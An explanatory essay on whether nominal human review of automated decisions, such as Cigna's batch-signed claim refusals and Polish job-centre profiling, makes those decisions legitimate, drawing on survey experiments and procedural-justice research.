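# Does human review make an automated decision legitimate when the reviewer has little power or rarely changes the outcome?

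## Human review of automated decisions, and how its legitimacy is measured

In human review of an automated decision, a person checks, approves or can change an automated system's output before or after it takes effect. Health insurers, employment offices and other bodies with large caseloads use it, and some laws require it. Reviews range from reading the whole file and making a fresh decision to signing a list. People may regard a decision as more legitimate when a human has reviewed it, but it is less clear whether that gain lasts once they learn that the reviewer has little power or rarely changes the outcome.

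In the autumn of 2021, a blood test confirmed that Nick van Terheyden, a physician in Maryland, had a vitamin D deficiency. Cigna, which managed his employer's health plan, refused to pay the $350 bill, saying the test was not medically necessary. One of its doctors signed the refusal letter. In March 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported how Cigna produced such letters, drawing on internal records and interviews with former staff. A program called PXDX compared the diagnosis on each claim with a list of the procedures Cigna accepted for it and flagged the mismatches. Company doctors then rejected the flagged claims in batches without opening the patients' files. Over two months in 2022 they refused more than 300,000 requests, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," one former Cigna doctor told the reporters. Cigna called the reporting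 biased and incomplete, and said the system existed to speed up payment for routine screenings. An outside doctor later found van Terheyden's test justified, and Cigna paid.

Patients sued Cigna. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California assumed the 1.2-second figure was true, as courts must on a motion to dismiss, and made no finding on it in its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). The judge did reject Cigna's reading of its own plan terms, which would let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button", a phrase from the ruling quoted in InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*.

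### Authority, discretion and the override rate

Formal authority is what the rules allow the reviewer to do: advise, veto or decide. Cigna told the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California that its doctors could approve or deny any claim the program sent them, so they had broad formal authority. Exercised discretion is how far the reviewer forms an independent judgment in practice, and according to the former employees, Cigna's doctors exercised almost none. The override rate is the share of reviewed cases in which the reviewer changes the system's output.

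These three can diverge, and the clearest record of this comes from Polish job centres. In 2014 the labour ministry introduced a program that sorted unemployed people into three "profiles" based on their answers to 24 questions. The profile determined what help a person could apply for, and roughly a third of the unemployed were put in the group that had no access to the regular programmes. A counsellor made the final choice and could change the profile after typing a justification. *Changing social citizenship through information technology* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska) reports from ministry figures that 49.3% of counsellors had changed a profile at least once, yet only 0.58% of all profiles were changed. Both figures can be true because counsellors had an average of 234 unemployed people each, so at that rate a counsellor would change one or two profiles.

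The counsellors exercised more judgment than the 0.58% figure captures. Eight of the 24 answers came from existing records, and a counsellor entered the other 16 after an interview, which lasted 5.2 minutes on average in December 2014. The unemployed person did not see the answer options. Homelessness was not among the listed obstacles to finding work, so counsellors improvised. One ticked "too much competition" if the lack of an address seemed to be the problem, and some made sure the homeless person was placed in the lowest profile whatever the score. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska call this discretion invisible to the software, because counsellors used it before the program produced a result they could override.

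A low override rate is also ambiguous because it can reflect either a good program or a lazy or frightened reviewer. If a program errs in one case out of a hundred, a careful reviewer who catches every error will change 1% of the results, but a careless one who flips results at random could also change 1%. In Poland, counsellors changed few results partly because the justification took time to write and the software warned them that it registered every change, which the ministry could then inspect.

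Reviewers may also see only some of the files. Since January 2026, Medicare, the American public health insurance programme for older and disabled people, has run a pilot called WISeR in six states, in which private companies use AI tools to assess requests for advance approval of certain procedures. *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions*, published by CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, requires a clinician with relevant expertise to review every refusal, while CMS wants approvals to be automatic wherever possible. Reviewing only refusals is sensible because those are the decisions that hurt patients. But the rule mostly settles who must review a refusal and leaves open how closely they look, even though the companies earn a share of the savings. Hanson (2026), in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*, reports that within weeks of the launch CMS was writing to four of the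 six contractors about backlogs, missing paperwork and patterns of denials that it questioned. This is evidence of trouble with the decisions, but it does not establish that the clinicians were signing without reading.

A reviewer who may only advise, such as a panel whose opinion an agency is free to ignore, has even less formal power. All these arrangements are forms of nominal review, in which a person is present or signs but has little effect on the result.

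### What the survey questions ask

Perceived legitimacy here means people's judgment that a decision was properly made and ought to be accepted, whether or not they like the result. This definition combines two earlier accounts of legitimacy that Waldman and Martin draw on in their 2022 survey study, *Governing algorithmic decisions*. Mark Suchman, writing on organisations, defined legitimacy as a general perception that an entity's actions are "desirable, proper, or appropriate" by the norms of a society. Tom Tyler, who studied why people obey the law, emphasised a felt obligation to comply voluntarily, regardless of personal gain.

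Survey researchers measure legitimacy in different ways. Waldman and Martin showed people one statement, "This decision is legitimate", and a slider from "Strongly Disagree" to "Strongly Agree", which they scored from −100 to +100 without showing the numbers. This single item avoids building a theory into the question, but it leaves each respondent to decide what "legitimate" means, and some may well take it to mean "legal". In an earlier study of decisions in the European Union, Christopher Starke and Marco Lünich split legitimacy into parts. They asked whether people like the respondent had taken part, whether the process was appropriate, fair and satisfying, and whether the decision would reach its goals. They also asked whether the respondent agreed with the decision, which the definition above is meant to exclude.

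Procedural fairness is how fair people consider the way a decision was reached, as distinct from its result. A question measuring it must therefore ask about the procedure, for instance how fair the respondent finds the steps that led to the decision. In *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making*, a review of 39 empirical studies, Starke, Baleis and colleagues (2021) distinguish it from distributive fairness (who gets what), informational fairness (whether people get an explanation) and interpersonal fairness, which for an algorithm they take to mean respecting privacy and not using protected data. The usual criteria for a fair procedure include consistency and revocability, meaning that someone can reverse a wrong decision. Human review bears directly on revocability, but only if the reviewer can and does reverse decisions.

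Trust is more about an actor than a decision. Waldman and Martin note that trustworthiness depends on ability, benevolence and integrity, and researchers might ask how far people trust an agency, its staff or its software to decide well. Acceptance concerns what people do or say they would do, such as whether they comply, appeal or choose this system over another. Researchers can ask about acceptance or observe it, but observed acceptance is easy to misread. According to ProPublica, Cigna estimated that only 5% of people would appeal a PXDX refusal, and former employees thought many patients would pay a bill of a few hundred dollars rather than fight it. Paying the bill is a form of acceptance, but it is weak evidence that a patient thought the decision was properly made.

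A finding on one measure may not hold on another. A doctor's signature might raise trust in the insurer without improving perceived procedural fairness among people who know how the doctor works. A reviewer might make a refusal feel fairer without making people less likely to appeal, and a reviewer who invites appeals might even increase them. Studies also use the same term for different things. Starke and colleagues found that some computer science studies used "procedural fairness" to mean only which personal data go into the model, while social scientists used it to mean the whole conduct of the decision. The evidence is also unevenly spread across places and subjects. Of the 39 studies they reviewed, 23 took place in the United States and eleven dealt with criminal justice, so a result about bail may not apply well to a job centre in Warsaw.

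### Vignette and conjoint experiments

Patients and benefit claimants seldom know what kind of review they had. One plaintiff in the Cigna case says he learned of PXDX from the press. Cigna gave evidence that three others' refusals had not come from PXDX, and they did not rebut it. Asking such people how legitimate they find the review would mostly measure their guesses about what it involved. Researchers therefore tend to describe a system to people who have never dealt with it, and to vary the description.

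In a vignette experiment, people rate short descriptions, or vignettes, whose details the researchers vary at random. Waldman and Martin gave each respondent thirty vignettes. The decisions ranged from which potholes a city repairs to who leaves prison on parole, and the stated error rates ranged from 10% to 50%. The oversight ranged from none, to a notice that a computer program decides, to a professional who oversees the decision. The 294 people who rated the automated versions gave 8,820 ratings. Because the details are combined at random, the difference in average rating between vignettes with and without an overseer measures the overseer's effect. The respondents came from an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and the researchers did not design the sample to represent the country because they wanted to measure the relative weight of the factors.

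In a conjoint experiment, people choose between options that differ at random on several features at once. For example, two benefit offices might differ in who checks the program, how often it errs, how long an answer takes and what it costs. The analysis estimates how much the chance that people pick an option changes when one feature changes. Respondents have to weigh the reviewer against accuracy or speed, which they do not have to do when rating one office on its own. But their choices are only comparative, since someone who thinks both offices are illegitimate still has to pick one.

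Respondents have nothing at stake in either method, and both methods depend on wording. The sample vignette describes the overseer in one sentence: "The organization hires a professional to oversee the decision." It leaves out whether the professional can change a decision, how long they spend on each one, and how often they disagree with the program.

### A model of what a reviewer adds

A small equation keeps these quantities apart:

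L = L0 + pH + sHk

L is the perceived legitimacy of a decision, on whatever scale the study uses. L0 is the score the same decision would get with no reviewer. H is 1 if a human reviews the decision and 0 if not. k is the reviewer's power as people hear it described, from 0 for someone who changes nothing to 1 for someone who examines and decides each case. The presence premium, p, is the legitimacy gained by adding a human reviewer, even one who does little. Sensitivity to power, s, is how much legitimacy rises as k goes from 0 to 1.

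The gain is p with a powerless reviewer and p + s with a fully empowered one. The retained share, p/(p + s), is the fraction of the gain from full review that remains when people hear that the review is nominal. Because this ratio has no units, it allows a rough comparison between a study that used a 200-point slider and one that used a seven-point scale. It becomes erratic when p + s is close to zero, and it can turn negative if people take a sham reviewer as an insult and rate the decision below one that no human reviewed.

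To estimate the retained share, a study needs conditions with no reviewer, a nominal reviewer and a powerful one. Many studies compare only a reviewer with no reviewer, so they estimate p + sk for whatever value of k respondents imagined. If p and s are both positive, the estimated share will be too high when the "nominal" reviewer still sounds somewhat useful or the "full" reviewer sounds less than fully in charge.

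The equation is a simplification. It assumes that a reviewer's power has a linear effect, but people may be indifferent to that power until it falls below some minimum. It also combines authority, discretion and the override rate into one number, k, although people may care about only one of them. Finally, it covers only the power a reviewer is described as having, which can differ from the reviewer's actual power. Van Terheyden's letter carried a medical director's signature, so a reader could reasonably have put k near 1, although by the former employees' account the true value was near 0.

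Three views of nominal review imply different effect sizes. The figures below are invented, on a scale from 0 to 100, to illustrate the data each view would predict.

| View | No reviewer | Nominal reviewer | Full reviewer | p | s | Retained share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A human's presence is enough | 40 | 56 | 60 | 16 | 4 | 80% |
| Review without power is discounted | 40 | 44 | 60 | 4 | 16 | 20% |
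| Results and reasons matter more | 40 | 42 | 44 | 2 | 2 | 50% |

If a human's presence is enough, p is large and s is small, and an agency loses little legitimacy by admitting that its reviewers seldom change anything. If people discount reviewers who lack power, s is large and p is small, and the same admission removes most of the legitimacy the reviewer had added. On the remaining view, both are small compared with the effects of accuracy, cost and the reasons given, which all work through L0. Halving the error rate might add twenty points, for example, while the best possible reviewer adds four. The retained share would then matter little at almost any value, because the reviewer adds so little legitimacy to begin with.

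## The view that a human's presence is enough

People can judge a procedure fairer because of something in it that cannot affect the result. Lind, Kanfer and Earley found this in *Voice, Control, and Procedural Justice* (1990), a laboratory experiment in which students worked towards a target that an experimenter set. Some students gave their opinion of the target before the experimenter set it, others gave it afterwards, too late to change the target, and the rest gave no opinion. Students who spoke beforehand rated the procedure fairest, but those who spoke too late still rated it fairer than those who never spoke.

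The late speakers had no influence over the target, so influence cannot explain why they were more satisfied with the procedure than the silent group. Researchers on procedural justice often explain such results by arguing that listening to people shows them they are respected and have standing. Influence mattered too, since speaking in time helped more than speaking late. If people value a human reviewer in the same way, part of that value would come from the reviewer's attention to the case, whether or not the result could change.

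This takes an extra step, because the students spoke for themselves and a patient usually never speaks to the doctor who signs the refusal. A reviewer who reads the whole file but cannot change the decision might still give the patient some of that respect, but a reviewer who spends 1.2 seconds on the file seems less likely to.

Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, tested the related idea that people value an appeal to a human for more than correcting mistakes. In a conjoint experiment, 1,919 American job seekers each made eight choices between two hiring systems. The systems differed in who made the decision, how many qualified applicants they wrongly rejected (10%, 20% or 30%), and whether a rejected applicant could have a human look again, among other features. If people want an appeal only because it corrects mistakes,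 they should want it more when mistakes are common, but they did not. Offering an appeal made people 15.6 percentage points more likely to choose a system, and the researchers could rule out a change of more than three points in this effect as the error rate rose from 10% to 30%. However, the descriptions did not say how well the appeals worked, so people who cared only about correcting mistakes could have given the same answers if they assumed that a bad employer also runs bad appeals.

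Having a human decide mattered more to respondents than an appeal. Compared with a system in which the AI decided alone, they were 28.7 points more likely to choose one labelled "AI suggests, human decides" and 25.7 points more likely to choose one labelled "AI screens applicants first, human decides". The average of these gains was about as large as the gain from cutting wrongful rejections from 30% to 10%. The second gain was about 90% as large as the first, even though applicants whom the AI screens out never reach the human. Respondents may not have thought this through, since both labels end with "human decides". The experiment supports the idea that people value procedure partly for its own sake, but it does not show that they value a reviewer who does little, because neither label describes nominal review.

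### Apparent and actual involvement

In *Strange Loops*, Brennan-Marquez, Levy and Susser (2019) distinguish whether a human influences an automated decision from whether a human appears to. They count a human as "in the loop" if that person has some meaningful influence over a particular case, from moving it up the queue to overriding the machine. Combining the two questions gives four kinds of system.

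| | A human has influence | No human has influence |
|---|---|---|
| **A human appears to have influence** | Manifest humanity, such as an ordinary court hearing | Skeuomorphic humanity, such as a clerk who cannot make exceptions |
| **No human appears to have influence** | Faux automation, such as a delivery robot that remote workers steer | Full automation, such as a lottery |

A skeuomorph is a feature that designers keep from an older version of a thing after it has lost its function, like the shutter click on a phone camera that has no shutter. In skeuomorphic humanity, the leftover feature is a person. Brennan-Marquez and colleagues give the example of a driver who tries to register a car with a digital insurance card and learns that the office accepts only paper ones. The clerk can listen to the complaint but has no authority to make an exception.

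Cigna's doctors are harder to classify. Their formal authority suggests manifest humanity, but former employees described work much closer to the clerk's. The table has no category for this mixture, and Brennan-Marquez and colleagues acknowledge that real involvement varies in degree.

Defenders of this view argue that appearances help make a system legitimate, because people who lose a case look for visible signs that the procedure was regular and fair. American judges must step aside even if they only look biased, since the appearance alone could damage faith in the courts. The law therefore sometimes protects appearances for their own sake. But this rule removes a bad appearance from a court that does hear cases, so it is a weaker argument for using a human's presence to make a process look fair when nobody considers the person's case.

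Brennan-Marquez and colleagues also give reasons to keep a visible human role in a system that a machine controls, such as helping people get used to a new technology and softening bad news. Many people think a doctor should deliver a grave prognosis in person, even if they would accept a machine's prediction. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* compares a purely symbolic human role to the on-screen picture of a credit card that makes paying by phone feel familiar.

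Some of these features work only on people who misunderstand them. A pedestrian crossing button that does nothing gives people a sense of control until they find out. Others work even when people know what they are. Phone users know there is no shutter, but they can still tell from the click that the phone has taken a picture. A patient may know that a program made the prognosis and still want to hear it from a doctor.

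If nominal review is like the crossing button, people approve of it because they think the reviewer has power, and their approval should disappear once they learn otherwise. The view that presence is enough depends on nominal review being more like the doctor's visit, in which case some approval should survive. *Strange Loops* is a conceptual article with no measurements to decide between the two, though it predicts that the driver will feel misled on learning that the clerk is powerless. Even if some approval did survive, that wouldn't settle whether an agency should take advantage of people's trust in a human's presence.

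### What one sentence about an overseer was worth

Waldman and Martin measured how much mentioning an overseer in a vignette changed people's ratings of public decisions. A separate group of 305 people rated similar decisions made by humans. The average ratings, on a scale from −100 to +100, were as follows:

| Arrangement | Average legitimacy rating |
|---|---|
| A program decides and a professional oversees the decision | 8.94 |
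| A program decides and the organisation notifies citizens | −3.86 |
| Humans decide | −8.72 |
| A program decides, with neither notice nor oversight | −26.39 |

Only decisions overseen by a professional had an average rating above zero. They scored 12.8 points higher than decisions with notice alone, or 11.08 points higher in a regression that controlled for the other details in each vignette. In the same regression, every ten-percentage-point rise in a program's error rate lowered its rating by 10.80 points. So a single sentence mentioning a professional raised ratings about as much as ten fewer mistakes in every hundred decisions.

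Waldman and Martin expected the overseer to help less with important decisions. They had asked 400 other people how critical each kind of decision was to someone's life, apparently on the same 200-point scale, and then compared how much the overseer helped across the five kinds of decision in the vignettes.

| Decision | Average importance | Gain from an overseer over notice |
|---|---|---|
| Pothole repairs | −8.0 | 2.34 |
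| School funding | 42.3 | 8.68 |
| Police patrols | 42.4 | 16.77 |
| Health services | 66.9 | 12.72 |
| Parole | 66.2 | 18.98 |

Adding an overseer raised perceived legitimacy most for parole, while the gain for potholes was too small to distinguish from zero. The gain did not always rise with a decision's importance, since it was larger for police patrols than for health services. Still, the overall pattern was the reverse of what Waldman and Martin had predicted. People rated important decisions as less legitimate than trivial ones when a vignette mentioned only notice, but made no clear distinction when it mentioned an overseer.

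The larger gain for parole has two possible explanations. A supporter of the presence view could say that people most want a human to acknowledge them when their freedom or health is at stake. But people also most want someone to catch mistakes when mistakes do the most harm, so we can't tell whether the gain comes from respect or error correction.

Waldman and Martin conclude that human oversight raises legitimacy even when a system makes many errors. As the stated error rate rose from 10% to 50%, the average rating of automated decisions fell from 17.74 to −0.08, −9.23, −19.65 and finally −25.61. These averages combine decisions with an overseer, with notice and with neither, so they do not show how much an overseer raised ratings at each error rate.

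If the effects of errors and oversight simply add together, a rough calculation suggests that people would rate overseen decisions above zero at error rates of up to 30%, and decisions with notice alone at up to 20%. They would rate decisions with neither below zero even at 10%. This suggests that people tolerate more mistakes from a program when it has an overseer, but only up to a point.

Comparing the overseer's gain at 10% errors with the gain at 50% would be more informative. An overseer who leaves half of all decisions wrong is evidently not correcting much. If people gave that overseer as much credit as one who works with a fairly accurate program, it would be good evidence that an overseer's presence counts even when they perform badly. Some doubt would remain even then, because respondents first read that "upon review" a certain share of decisions were incorrect, and then that the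 organisation hires a professional. Some could have thought the professional was there to fix those errors.

### What respondents could have imagined

The vignettes did not specify the overseer's powers, so the study cannot separate the presence premium, p, from sensitivity to power, s. Suppose the gain were 12.8 points. It could all be p, and people would then give a powerless overseer the same credit. But if it were all s, because everyone imagined an overseer who examines and decides each case, a truthful statement that the overseer changes nothing would eliminate the gain.

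The second possibility is quite plausible, because someone who reads that a professional oversees parole decisions would probably assume that the professional can stop a bad one. The study therefore estimates the effect of having an overseer whose role is left unspecified. That is the right estimate for an agency whose public knows nothing more, but it does not show what would happen if the agency published its override rate.

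It is also not certain which wording respondents saw. In Waldman and Martin's table of wording and appendix examples, the organisation hires a "privacy professional", but the example in the main text omits "privacy". A privacy professional would normally look after personal data and might have no say over which prisoner goes free. If respondents saw "privacy professional" and took it literally, the result would be stronger evidence for the presence view, because the overseer would have gained approval without obvious power over the decision. They may equally have overlooked the word "privacy".

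The size of the gain depends on the comparison condition. In the condition with neither notice nor oversight, participants read, "The organization does not notify citizens or provide oversight over the decision." They may have been punishing the organization for this admitted secrecy. Most vignettes in other experiments, and most letters from real agencies, would leave the subject out. The condition with notice is therefore the fairer comparison, though telling people that a program makes the decision may itself raise legitimacy.

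People would plausibly rate a vignette that mentioned neither notice nor oversight somewhere between the two. The overseer's gain over silence would then be between 12.8 and 35.3 points. Anyone who quotes the larger figure as the value of human review is also counting the drop in ratings caused by open secrecy.

The low rating for human decisions counts against a simple version of the presence view. If human involvement were enough to make a decision legitimate, people should have rated human decisions highly, but they rated them below automated decisions with notice. People may prefer a human who checks a machine to a human who acts alone. The comparison is rough, though, because different respondents rated the human decisions, and the vignettes attributed those decisions to "a group of individuals" with no mention of notice or oversight. Some of those vignettes also said that the group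 had used people's online browsing data, which lowered ratings by 22.76 points for human deciders but only 8.33 for programs.

### The same idea in business decisions

Martin and Waldman also tested a nearly identical sentence on decisions by companies. The vignettes in *Are Algorithmic Decisions Legitimate?* (2022) covered online adverts, song suggestions, video removals, hiring and insurance claims. In some, respondents read that "the organization hired a professional to oversee the automated decision". In others, they read about notice, an outside audit, an impact assessment or an appeal to a review board. The rating question and scale were the same as in the study of public decisions.

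Four of the nine surveys included these kinds of oversight. Their vignettes differed in whether they also gave the outcome for the person and a basis for the decision (the person's online activity, their race or the day of the week). The table shows how the overseer and the appeal changed the rating compared with notice.

| What else the vignette included | Respondents | Overseer | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
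| Nothing further | 520 | −6.49 | 4.54 |
| Basis for the decision | 469 | −2.78 | 1.10 |
| Outcome and basis | 470 | 0.28 | 1.65 |
| Outcome | 500 | −0.44 | 8.33 |

The overseer made decisions look less legitimate in the simplest of the four surveys, and its effects in the other three were too small to distinguish from zero. Martin and Waldman, who had predicted that stronger oversight would bring more legitimacy, describe the result as a surprise. It is a serious problem for the general claim that adding a human helps, because the same researchers used almost the same wording in two studies and found the effect in only one.

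The appeal did better, with clear gains in the first and last surveys. It helped most when the person had received a bad outcome. In one survey, bad outcomes averaged −4.07 with no oversight sentence and 17.89 with an appeal, while good outcomes scored 33.23 and 35.83. People seem to have cared most about review when they had a bad outcome to reverse. But an appeal also lets the person object, so part of its gain could come from being heard, as it did for the students who spoke too late.

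The surveys without an oversight sentence also allow a rough comparison between mentioning an overseer and not mentioning one, which the study of public decisions could not provide. The comparison is rough because different people answered each survey and the calculation assumes that every kind of oversight appeared equally often. In the simplest vignettes, decisions with an overseer scored about 11 points lower than those with no mention of oversight, but they scored about 11 points higher when the vignette gave both an outcome and a basis. In the other two comparisons, mentioning an overseer added less than four points. Mentioning an overseer may make people suspicious when nothing seems wrong and reassure them when something does, but two large differences in opposite directions are weak evidence for that explanation.

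Several differences between the two studies could explain why the overseer helped only with public decisions. In every public vignette, the program made mistakes in at least 10% of cases, which gave the overseer something to correct. The business vignettes gave no error rates. If this explains the difference, people valued the overseer for correcting mistakes, and the presence view loses some of its best evidence. People may also expect a public official to look after them and a company's employee to look after the company. Or they may have reacted to the wording. In the business vignettes, "the individual is told" about the overseer, which can sound like a company's reassurance. Neither study varied these features separately.

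### When people distrust the human

The presence view also assumes that people expect the human to treat them decently. *Power in the Loop* (2026), a conference paper, studied China's COVID-19 Health Code, which combined an algorithm's assessment of infection risk with decisions by officials. It found that when people were confident that they posed no risk, they were less likely to call a quarantine order reasonable if officials had taken part in the final decision than if a big-data model had made it alone. The difference remained after the analysis accounted for trust in local and central government.

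Ethnic minorities, women and people with rural household registration were especially likely to see the fully automated decision as more legitimate. The researchers suggest that these groups expected officials to discriminate against them. Communist Party members were more likely to favour human involvement, perhaps because they could expect officials to use discretion to help them.

These officials had real power, so the study does not show how people judge a nominal reviewer. It does show that adding a human can make people view a decision less favorably, and that the same human can reassure one group and worry another. An official who could not change the result might have seemed less threatening to people who feared discrimination.

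## The view that review without power is discounted

On this view, people want a review because it may change the result, so a reviewer who cannot change results, or never does, gives them little reason to think better of the decision. The Cigna doctor's signature on the company's refusal to pay Nick van Terheyden therefore added no legitimacy, unlike the outside doctor's review, after which Cigna paid.

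Rough arithmetic supports this view. A review's value to the person who requests it is the chance that it changes the result, multiplied by the benefit of that change, minus the trouble of asking and waiting. If a reviewer reverses one refusal in a hundred, having a $350 bill reviewed brings an average gain of about $3.50, which hardly justifies a phone call. If the reviewer never reverses a refusal, the person is better off not asking.

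That explains why people might not bother with a nominal review, but not why they would think the decision less legitimate. A review can be proper without helping the patient, for example when the original refusal was correct. The view therefore also assumes that people judge a review by whether it can do its job, which they take to be catching bad decisions. If so, they are unlikely to give even partial credit for a review that has no power to correct them.

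### Control over the process and over the decision

The psychologist John Thibaut and the law professor Laurens Walker gave this idea its standard form in *Procedural Justice* (1975). They distinguished two kinds of control in a dispute. Process control is control over the evidence and arguments the decision-maker hears, while decision control is the power to decide the outcome. In an ordinary American trial, the parties have most of the process control, and a judge or jury has decision control.

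In one of their experiments, students competed in a mock business contest and then stood trial for spying on a rival team. Some had their own lawyer, while for others a single lawyer working for the judge presented the facts for both sides. The students with their own lawyer thought the trial was fairer and were more satisfied with it, even when they lost.

Thibaut and Walker argued that people value process control because it gives them indirect influence over the result. A party who chooses the evidence can make a favourable decision more likely, even though they cannot decide the case. They have this influence only if the person who hears the evidence can act on it. If a program has already decided and the reviewer only signs, a patient could send a medical file and nobody with decision control would weigh it.

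Influence can't be the whole explanation, since the students in Lind, Kanfer and Earley's experiment who spoke too late to affect the decision still preferred that to not speaking at all. But Thibaut and Walker's account does predict the extra gain among those who spoke before the decision was made.

### How people want automated decisions reviewed

In *What's the Appeal?*, Lyons, Wijenayake and colleagues (2022) asked people how they would want someone to review an algorithm's decision to refuse them a loan. Their conjoint experiment varied who the reviewer was, how the review worked and how long it took. People preferred a human reviewer, a chance to take part and a quick answer. According to Wang and colleagues, the type and speed of review mattered more to these borrowers than the reviewer's identity.

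If people mainly wanted a review to involve a human, the reviewer's identity should have mattered most. But a feature's weight in a conjoint experiment depends on the range of options the researchers offer. Speed would look much more important if the choice were between waiting one day and six months than if it were between one day and two.

People also judged human review with participation to be the fairest arrangement. Their reasons included a better chance of a favourable result, a full understanding of their situation, human involvement and dignity. Wanting a better chance of a favourable result fits the control view, while valuing dignity fits the view that presence is enough, so people may well hold both views.

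Lyons, Miller and Velloso (2023), in *Algorithmic Decisions, Desire for Control, and the Preference for Human Review*, proposed that people prefer human reviewers because they want control over the process to improve their chance of a favourable outcome, and they expect a human to be easier to influence than an algorithm. In an online study, people with a greater desire for control over their lives had a stronger preference for human review. People valued interacting with the reviewer because it let them influence the reviewer and make sure the reviewer understood them.

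This is good evidence that control is part of the attraction, but the two attitudes are only correlated. Researchers cannot randomly assign people a desire for control, and people who want more control may differ in other ways, such as how much they trust software. People might also value being understood even when it has no effect on the result.

Other research supports the belief that humans are easier to influence. In *A cold, technical decision-maker* (2020), a qualitative study in four countries, people thought algorithmic decision-making reduced the flexibility and compassion they wanted from a decision-maker. But a sympathetic clerk with no authority to make exceptions can offer only compassion, not flexibility.

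In a 2025 study, Lyons and colleagues varied the reviewer's independence, among other features. People preferred a human reviewer whom they could speak to and who could make a fresh decision, meaning one that starts from the facts of the case rather than only checking whether the program's answer looks acceptable.

The preference is for a reviewer who *can* decide afresh, so it doesn't show how people would react to one who can but doesn't, as with Cigna's doctors. A truthful description of the doctors' formal authority might have satisfied people who wanted a fresh decision.

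*Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Yurrita, Verma and colleagues, 2025) similarly defines human intervention as requiring both the competence and the authority to change the output. That is a sensible standard for designers, but a member of the public who reads "a human reviewed this decision" may apply a looser one.

### Fewer mistakes or a better chance of winning

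A reviewer can help people by correcting the program's mistakes, or by being open to persuasion even when there is no mistake to correct. The hiring experiment by Wang and colleagues is evidence against the idea that people value review only for correcting mistakes, but it is much weaker evidence against the idea that they want influence.

Job seekers were 28.5 percentage points more likely to choose a hiring system that wrongly rejected 10% of qualified applicants than one that wrongly rejected 30%. At that rate, about 1.4 points for each percentage point of error, eliminating the remaining 10% would increase the likelihood by about 14 points. Offering an appeal added a fairly steady 15.6 points, so even at a 10% error rate, job seekers valued an appeal about as much as they would have valued eliminating wrongful rejections.

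If people expected an appeal to correct a fixed share of mistakes, it should also have been worth three times as much at a 30% error rate as at 10%. An appeal with an average value of 15.6 points would go from about 8 points to about 23. The actual change was no more than three points. This calculation assumes that people's preferences are linear, and Wang and colleagues caution that the effects are not exact rates of exchange, but the predicted change of about 15 points is still much larger than the actual one.

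Supporters of the control view can answer that applicants want the job more than they want an accurate hiring system. Someone who may not be qualified still gains from having a human to persuade, and that gain doesn't depend on how many qualified applicants the program turns away. Lyons and colleagues propose this motive. AIhub's *Benefits and control influence the acceptance of automated decision-making* (2023) describes research at Radboud University that also found that people readily accept an algorithm's decisions if they expect to benefit.

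Another result from the hiring experiment is harder to explain by a wish for influence. Job seekers were almost as willing to have the AI screen applicants first as to have it only make suggestions, although applicants it screens out have no human to persuade. The small difference in willingness stayed about the same as mistakes became more common. The job seekers may have pictured themselves among the applicants who got through.

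Job seekers did put more value on protections they could use themselves. The option of a human evaluation from the start was worth 12.9 points, a little less than an appeal. An independent bias audit, which may improve the system for everyone but doesn't get a rejected applicant reconsidered, was worth only 6.8 points.

Wang and colleagues contrast their results with those of Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023), who used vignettes about lending. Participants in that study valued being able to contest a decision, but adding a human supervisor did not affect how fair they thought the decision was. Wang and colleagues suggest that the human mattered more in their own experiment partly because they labelled who made the decision, whereas the lending vignettes described who supervised it. If so, people distinguish between a human who controls the decision and one who watches.

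### Consultation that turns out to be empty

Someone who takes part in a review and then learns that it could never have helped may feel worse than someone who had no review. Most relevant research is about consultation, in which people give an opinion before someone else decides.

In a 1977 experiment on unfair rewards, the psychologist Robert Folger found that having a voice, meaning a chance to state an opinion, reduced people's sense of injustice even when it did not improve their outcome. But in *Effects of "Voice" and Peer Opinions on Responses to Inequity* (1979), Folger, Rosenfield and colleagues found that when people learned that their peers also considered the outcome unfair, those who had stated an opinion were less satisfied than those who had not. This reversal became known as the frustration effect.

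People who lose can suppose that the decision-maker listened and had good reasons. The peers' opinion plausibly mattered because this is harder to believe when everyone else also thinks the result was unfair. A published override rate near zero might raise the same doubt in people who had appealed and lost.

The frustration effect is rare, according to Allan Lind and Tom Tyler's review of the research in *The Social Psychology of Procedural Justice* (1988). Having a voice usually made a procedure seem fairer even to people who lost, and the exceptions tended to occur when people had another reason to distrust the procedure. Cigna's patients would have had such a reason, because Cigna employed the reviewers and saved money on each refusal.

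Later researchers used the term pseudo voice for consultation by managers who have no intention of considering what employees say. De Vries, Jehn and Terwel (2012), in *When Employees Stop Talking and Start Fighting*, surveyed employees and found that those who thought their managers disregarded their views spoke up less, and that speaking up less was associated with more conflict at work. The survey cannot show which caused which, since conflict in a team may also lead people to think worse of their manager.

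These findings apply better to appeals than to a doctor's signature on a refusal. A person who appeals has to write a letter, collect evidence and wait, and will probably resent learning that nobody could have acted on the appeal. A patient who never knew that a doctor had to sign the refusal put no effort or hope into the review. That patient might still feel deceived on reading about the 1.2 seconds, but the experiments on voice did not test that reaction. In the equation, a true frustration effect would appear as a negative presence premium.

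### From preferring a strong reviewer to marking down a weak one

Most people would choose a reviewer who can reverse a decision over one who can't. But people who encounter only the weaker reviewer may not see the decision as less legitimate, because they may not notice that the reviewer lacks this power.

Christopher Hsee demonstrated the problem in *The Evaluability Hypothesis* (1996) by asking people for offers on two used music dictionaries. One had 10,000 entries and looked new, and the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. People who saw both offered more for the larger one, $27 against $19. But people who saw only one offered an average of $24 for the smaller dictionary and $20 for the larger. Few people know how many entries a music dictionary should have, so the number meant little to them without a comparison.

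An override rate could be just as hard to judge alone. Someone who reads that Polish counsellors changed 0.58% of profiles may not know whether that is low, although they would prefer a counsellor who changed 10% if the program often erred. A statement about formal authority, such as "the reviewer cannot change the decision", is easier to interpret because it needs no comparison. People might therefore discount a reviewer without authority even if they ignored a low override rate.

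Choices can also make a small difference look large. Suppose a hundred people each rate a decision at 40 with no reviewer, 59 with a nominal reviewer and 60 with a powerful one. All hundred would choose the powerful reviewer over the nominal one, but the retained share would be 95%, because the nominal reviewer adds 19 points and the powerful one adds 20.

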